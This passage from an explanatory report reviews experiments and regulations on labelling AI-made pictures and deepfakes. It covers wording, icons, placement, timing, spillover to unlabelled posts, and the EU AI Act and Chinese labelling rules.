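The first row shows the benefit lawmakers hope for, but the effects in the next two rows outweigh it. People who saw labels were very slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones (p = .046). In the flood example, the label would make a few more people doubt that the school had flooded, and the lack of a label on the old photograph would make a few more believe the false caption. Correct labels alone would probably change belief in the posts with AI-made pictures more than the table suggests, because the table includes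 the group that saw labeling mistakes.

The instructions may have exaggerated these effects by encouraging people to use the labels as clues. The researchers asked people to identify false claims and told those in the labelled groups that the platform flagged AI-made pictures. They found too few true posts with AI-made pictures online, so they made true posts by rewriting the captions of false ones.

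Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar spillover: seeing some labelled pictures increased belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. The increase was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI-made pictures, although the difference was not significant. All the real photographs showed real events, so believing them more was not a mistake, as it would be for a photograph with a false caption.

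Earlier research on text helps explain why people doubt true stories. In 2024 Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. People assumed that AI had produced the entire story. If readers make the same assumption about a label on a picture, the label should specify what the AI did, for example "Picture made with AI, report by our staff". None of these experiments tested that wording.

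Other results for text are mixed. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested AI disclosure on science posts with 433 people. According to The Debrief, disclosure made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,601 Americans and reported the result in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. A policy argument may be equally good whoever wrote it, but a picture stops being evidence that something happened once people know that AI made it. Results for text are therefore a poor guide to labels on pictures that people take as evidence.

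### Giving a reason for using AI

A newsroom can also explain why it used an AI-made picture. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, tested such explanations with 1,171 people. People responded more favourably when told that the picture protected victims' privacy than when told that it saved money or when given a plain disclaimer. But whatever the explanation, they trusted the news organisation less and were less accepting of AI in journalism than when they saw a real photograph.

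The editor of the flood report could therefore write "We used an AI illustration to protect the children's privacy", if that was the real reason. The explanation may make the choice seem more legitimate, but readers still can't tell from it whether the water reached the classroom windows, as it does in the picture. A suitable real photograph would be better.

Readers' opinion of a picture may also matter less than their opinion of its subject. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 817 American adults professional-looking portraits in December 2023. Half the portraits were real and half were AI-made, and the captions credited either an AI tool or a photography company, regardless of which was true. The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale (p = .041). Ratings of the person were also slightly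 lower on nine-point scales, by 0.02 points for attractiveness and 0.05 for trustworthiness, but neither difference was significant.

Long and colleagues conclude that the label mainly affects judgments of the image, but they report no direct test of whether the effects differed. The average effect was larger on quality (about 0.12 standard deviations) than on trustworthiness (about 0.03), but each had a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI caption also included the detail that the tool had worked from real photographs of the person, which may have reassured people. A label without that detail might damage the person's reputation more.

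The average may combine opposite reactions. People who said they knew little about AI rated both the picture and the person lower when they saw the AI caption, while people who said they knew a lot tended to rate labelled AI pictures and the people in them higher. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers asked people how much they knew about AI only after they had rated the portraits.

### Are people still influenced after a warning?

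Even a clear warning may not stop people from relying on what they have seen. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered videos in which a person appears to say or do something they never did. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe, and in the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

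In the second experiment, 87 percent of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of it. The warning reduced this to 47 percent, still far above the 10 percent among people who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession. In the third, the warning reduced the share from 88 to 56 percent. In each experiment, about half of the people who were warned and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it when judging guilt.

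The second experiment also tested a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". It did not make people more likely to think this video was fake, but it reduced their belief in the official's guilt about as much as the specific warning did. It also made people who saw a *real* video of the confession less sure of his guilt (p = .011). Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. Each group had only about 40 people, so the two warnings may differ more than they appear to here.

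Some of the remaining influence may come from the task. Participants used a fake video to judge a person in a made-up story, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation showed this confusion.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger study with a different story. In it, 2,500 people in Britain read an account of a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The warning covered both process and harm by calling the video a deepfake and saying its content was "likely to be false".

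The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt by about 0.8 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, much more than any label changed belief in the studies of still pictures. However, people had to look at the warning for at least five seconds, which few would do on social media. People who saw the warning also still believed more strongly that the politician was guilty than did people who had only read the account. In the second experiment, this gap was at least about one standard deviation, even when a voiceover had also told people that the witness had convictions for fraud.

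Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story. If the politician wasn't driving, someone else was, but the account named no other suspect, so people still relied on the only name they had. The word "likely" may also have left room for some belief. A warning that named the real driver would test the first explanation, and one that called the accusation definitely false would test the second.

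These studies used videos, and a still picture might be easier to disregard. But the problem doesn't seem limited to fictional cases. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

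### For and against process labels

The best argument for process labels is that a platform can apply them without deciding what is true. Software can sometimes tell from data stored in the file whether AI made a picture. Deciding that a post is misleading takes longer, and the person who posted it may dispute the decision. Process labels can also help people trace where a picture came from. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, from the American privacy group EPIC, gives the example of someone who needs to prove to a judge that a defamatory video is AI-made. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76 percent of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

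One objection to process labels, which EPIC raises, is that disclosing the use of AI does not correct inaccurate information. Tech Policy Press adds that content made without AI can also be inaccurate or harmful. The flood photograph with the false date is an example.

Process labels are also less neutral and harder to check than they seem. A platform may intend "AI-generated" to describe only the picture, but many readers believe the story less too. A screenshot can remove the data that identify a picture as AI-made. Meta found that there is no obvious point at which a photograph with AI edits becomes an AI-made picture.

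These objections are good reasons not to rely on process labels alone, but they don't justify hiding how a picture was made. A reader who sees a realistic picture of a flooded school will usually assume it is a photograph. If the picture is AI-made and has no label, that assumption is false even when the report is true.

### Writing a context note

A context note can correct the specific mistake readers would otherwise make. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which warning labels did not change how much people interacted with posts overall, but contextual or well-explained warnings could reduce interaction. However, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) notes that clear, detailed labels can increase trust but may also make people sceptical.

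For the old photograph, a note could read: "This photograph shows the high street during the 2015 flood. The street is dry today." The first sentence explains where the picture came from, so readers don't have to wonder whether it is fake, and the second corrects the claim. If Spearing and colleagues are right about gaps, this note should work better than "Misleading" because it replaces the false account with a true one.

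For the AI-made picture, the note could read, "Illustration made with AI. It is not a photograph of the flood that closed the school yesterday." This confirms the report while making clear that details such as the depth of the water are invented. "This image is not real" would be worse, because readers might think it meant the flood was not real.

The writer of a note often doesn't know when or where a photograph was taken, because a search for earlier copies may show only when it first appeared online. In that case the note should give only that date, for example, "This photograph has been online since 2015, so it cannot show this morning's street." This is enough to refute the caption without replacing one unsupported date with another.

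## How do a label's icon, size, position and timing change its effect?

The words on a label probably matter more than its icon. Researchers know much less about size, position and timing, because most experiments changed several features at once or made sure everyone noticed the label.

### Four ways a label can fail

A reader scrolling quickly past the AI-made picture of the flooded school may not see its label. Others may see the label but misunderstand it, as some people did in the focus groups for *AI Generated or AI Modified* (2025) when they mistook AI-labelled posts for adverts. Some may think the label also applies to the true report below the picture, and doubt both. Even readers who see the label and understand it correctly may still share the post.

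If few people notice a label, its average effect will be small even if it strongly affects those who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label lowers belief by 0.3 standard deviations among people who notice it, but only 30 percent do. The average drop among everyone shown the label is then 0.09 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 1,900 people per group to detect it reliably. In a laboratory experiment where everyone notices the label, researchers would measure the full 0.3.

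*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of designs, tested ten labels but removed participants who couldn't correctly answer a question about what the label said. It therefore can't show which design is easiest to miss. The group that saw the longest and most detailed label ended up with 62 people, while the others had 81 to 98. That difference may be chance, or more people may have failed to take in that label.

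### Ten designs compared

The 911 remaining participants each saw eight pictures of politicians or celebrities, laid out as social media posts. Four pictures were real and four were AI-made or altered. A control group saw no labels. Each of the other ten groups saw one label design on all eight pictures, including the real ones.

People were most convinced that AI had made or altered the pictures when the label "Made with AI" appeared at the bottom of the picture, with belief averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale. Moving the label to the top and adding a diamond-shaped icon made almost no difference, with belief averaging 3.46. Both averages were more than 0.4 standard deviations above the control group's.

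A red warning sign that read "Deepfake content" and covered part of the picture was significantly less convincing. Some participants said they weren't sure that "deepfake" meant AI, which suggests the wording made the sign less convincing, but the sign also differed in colour and position.

The choice among the ten labels accounted for only about 0.6 percent of the variation in belief. Even the statistically significant differences are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people.

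The labels also made people suspicious of the real photographs, so the usefulness of a convincing label depends on how well the system chooses which images to label.

Trust in the label followed a different order. The most trusted design (3.44 out of 5) was a detailed panel based on Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording how a file was made. But it was one of the less effective designs at telling people that AI was involved. (The paper says that people trusted the red warning least, but its own table gives that design 3.20 and another one 3.00.)

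None of this clearly changed what people said they would do. Willingness to share averaged 2.11 with labels and 2.04 without, and the difference was not significant. But the control group had only 81 people, so the difference would have had to be nearly a quarter of a standard deviation to be significant. Wittenberg and colleagues used a much larger sample and also found that the label "AI-Generated" had little effect on sharing. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement with AI-labelled content fell, and points out that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI.

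### Icon, words or both

An icon takes up little space and needs no translation, but people have to learn what it means. Many apps mark AI features with a "sparkles" symbol. *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (Friedman, 2026) says this symbol is not enough under European guidelines. In the experiment by Gamage and colleagues, the letters "CR", the symbol for Content Credentials, meant little to some participants until they read the details.

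In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared clear, ambiguous and missing labels in two experiments with 760 people. Ambiguous labels could lead people to avoid the content, apparently because conflicting information made them uncomfortable.

An icon helps a blind reader only if it comes with text that a screen reader can find. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite interviews in which visually impaired people struggled with AI labels because of poor or inconsistent design. The best choice is therefore plain words with an optional icon.

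### Position and size

In the most detailed eye-tracking study of AI labels on pictures, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people AI-made and real faces. Each face was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label. The labels did not clearly change how soon people first looked at the picture. When an AI-made face had a label, people's eyes paused about 4 percent more often, but each pause was about 5 percent shorter, so total viewing time hardly changed.

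Mitrevska and colleagues infer that a label's placement affects how people divide their attention between label and picture. That is plausible, but they didn't compare placements. They also conclude that viewers depend on the label because the face gives no reliable clue. This is hard to reconcile with their method, since they deliberately chose AI-made faces that an earlier group could recognise as AI-made.

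Without a good test of position, designers have to choose on practical grounds. A label on the picture stays in a screenshot, though anyone can crop it out if it sits near the edge. A label beside the caption leaves the whole picture visible but is lost when someone saves the picture alone. Participants in the experiment by Gamage and colleagues disliked labels that covered the picture, and many wanted them smaller or in a corner.

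A label's position might also help readers see which part of the post it applies to. "Made with AI" could go on the picture, and "The street is dry today" beside the false caption it corrects. When AI has altered only part of a photograph, a label could point to that part. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), researchers know little about how to link labels to altered areas.

The evidence on size is indirect. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe two 2020 experiments in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put fact-checking warnings on some false headlines. The warnings had more effect in the second experiment, which Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute to larger, more noticeable labels. But participants weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, so something else may explain the difference.

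Even a large label may lose its effect once people have seen it thousands of times. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* warns that people will learn to scroll past labels they see constantly, including during an election or breaking news. This is a reason to reserve the most prominent labels for posts that could mislead people.

### Always visible or one tap away

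A platform can show a short label that opens an explanation. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) describes a YouTube label that reads "Altered or synthetic content" and opens a description of how the content was made. Some of the people who saw the Content Credentials panel asked for this design because the panel had so much text that they found it easy to ignore.

More detail can also change what people do. *See, trust, and interact* randomly assigned 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, to see no disclosure of AI use, a simple one or a detailed one. Detailed disclosure strongly reduced their sharing of news, but with about 20 students per group, the size of that effect is very uncertain.

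Hiding a label's details behind a tap makes sense for extra information, such as which program made the picture, but not for corrections. If readers have to tap to learn that a flood photograph dates from 2015, most of them will probably never find out.

### Before, with or after the picture

A label shown before a picture can prepare people to doubt it, and one shown afterwards can correct what they have just concluded. In a 2021 experiment, Nadia Brashier and colleagues labeled headlines "true" or "false" before, during or after people read them. A week later, people who had seen the label after each headline were best at telling true headlines from false ones.

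This result may not carry over to AI labels, because "AI-generated" describes a picture rather than correcting a claim, as a verdict of "false" does. Someone scrolling through a feed may also move on before the label appears, whereas people in an experiment stay for the verdict. The studies of deepfake warnings described above put the warning before the video and didn't compare it with a later one. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) did vary whether an AI label appeared before, with or after an advert, while tracking people's eyes. But a label that suits an advert may not suit news, where readers are trying to find out what happened.

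### What cigarette warnings can teach

Researchers have tested picture warnings most thoroughly on cigarette packs. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 studies with 33,613 people. Warnings with pictures held attention better than text alone and did more to increase intentions to quit.

*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review, includes a 2016 trial by Noel Brewer (not the Brewer who studied posts about AI art) and colleagues that also measured behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to have either picture warnings or text-only warnings on their packs for four weeks. In the picture group, 40 percent tried to quit, compared with 34 percent in the text group. At the end of the trial, 5.7 percent of the picture group and 3.8 percent of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

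The difference in quit attempts is equivalent to a d of about 0.14, similar to many effects of news pictures, but it means that about six more smokers in every hundred tried to quit.

A later paper on the trial found that the pictures increased attention, emotional reactions and conversations about the warnings but changed almost no beliefs or attitudes. So a warning can change what people do without changing what they believe, perhaps because it keeps reminding them of what they already know.

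Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, tested picture warnings for three months on daily smokers who weren't ready to quit. The warnings made them think more about quitting, but did not affect whether they quit or how much they smoked. A study of smokers in four countries, also in the review, found that picture and text warnings both lost some of their effect over time.

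Alarming pictures suit cigarette warnings better than AI labels. Every cigarette is harmful, so a warning that puts people off smoking succeeds even if they learn nothing from it. A label on an AI-made picture has to inform people without putting them off true reports. An alarming symbol above the report on the flooded school might reduce sharing by making people doubt a flood that really happened.

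### What labels do to posts without them

When some posts have labels, readers may assume that the others are fine. In Pennycook and colleagues' first headline experiment, warnings lowered belief in the labelled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.011. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, possibly because its labels were bigger. If so, making labels more noticeable also increases belief in unlabelled headlines.

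In a study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, labels lowered belief in the AI-made pictures that carried them by about 0.092. Seeing labels also raised belief in real photographs by 0.024 and in unlabelled AI-made pictures by 0.011, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Even an increase that small could matter, because a platform may have far more unlabelled posts than labelled ones.

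Suppose a platform has 100 misleading AI-made pictures and labels half of them. It also has 170 old photographs with false captions, which an AI label can't cover.

- Belief in the 50 labelled pictures falls by a total of 50 × 0.092 = 4.6.
- Belief in the 50 unlabelled AI-made pictures rises by 50 × 0.011, about 0.6.
- Belief in the 170 photographs rises by 170 × 0.024, about 4.1.

The increases would roughly cancel out the benefit. This is only an illustration, because the experiment included no photographs with false captions. But the results of Höltervennhoff and colleagues, described above, suggest the same thing.

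Pennycook and colleagues found that unlabelled headlines no longer gained belief when some of the true headlines also carried a "Verified" label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Human-made" might do the same for pictures. The comparison is weak, however, because "Verified" means that someone has checked the claim, while "Human-made" describes only how the picture was made. Like "Captured with a camera", it could seem to confirm a false caption.

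### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it was made with AI. The law's definition of a deepfake includes pictures that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so it probably covers a realistic AI-made picture of the flooded school. It doesn't cover an unaltered photograph with a false date. The disclosure must be clear, accessible to disabled people and visible by the time someone first sees the content, so a label that appears only afterwards isn't enough.

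A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to comply with EU rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that provide AI systems and follow the code must mark most content with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark (PPC Land, *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, 2026). Readers see neither. For visible labels, the EU offers a free common icon. When the drafters published their first version of the code in December 2025, they asked for eye-tracking studies, experiments and surveys to help them design the icon (request reproduced in Diritto Bancario, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza*, 2025).

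China's measures for labelling AI-made content took effect on 1 September 2025. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that a month earlier, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou posted an AI-made video of his "new Maybach", and old friends called to ask for loans. Such a video now needs both a visible label and hidden data in the file. Under the accompanying technical standard, the height of a label's text on a picture must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side, which is 3.5 millimetres if that side fills the width of a 7-centimetre phone screen.

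Chinese platforms must also label content that they only suspect is AI-made. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the video app Douyin adds a cautionary tag to such content if the creator hasn't declared it. This tag reflects the platform's uncertainty more accurately than "AI-generated" would, but it gives readers one more distinction to understand.

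Meta has made its label less prominent on pictures that AI had only edited. After changing the wording to "AI info", it moved the label for these pictures into the post's menu. But even a small edit can change a picture's meaning, for example by adding a weapon to someone's hand.

The table compares these requirements with the experiments described here.

| Display rule | Closest test on users |
|---|---|
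| EU: disclose no later than first exposure | Labels shown with AI-made pictures reduced belief, but the experiments didn't compare different times |
| EU: common icon | Gamage and colleagues tested a different icon, together with words |
| China: text at least 5 percent of the shortest side | No experiment varied size alone |
| China: tag for suspected AI content | No direct test |
| Meta: label in the menu for AI edits | No direct test |

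Most of the evidence comes from people who knew they were in a study, and it supports requiring disclosure that AI made a picture rather than any particular way of displaying it. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered plan to compare four versions of an AI label with no label on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. An experiment on a working platform could measure what users do, including those who never notice the label.
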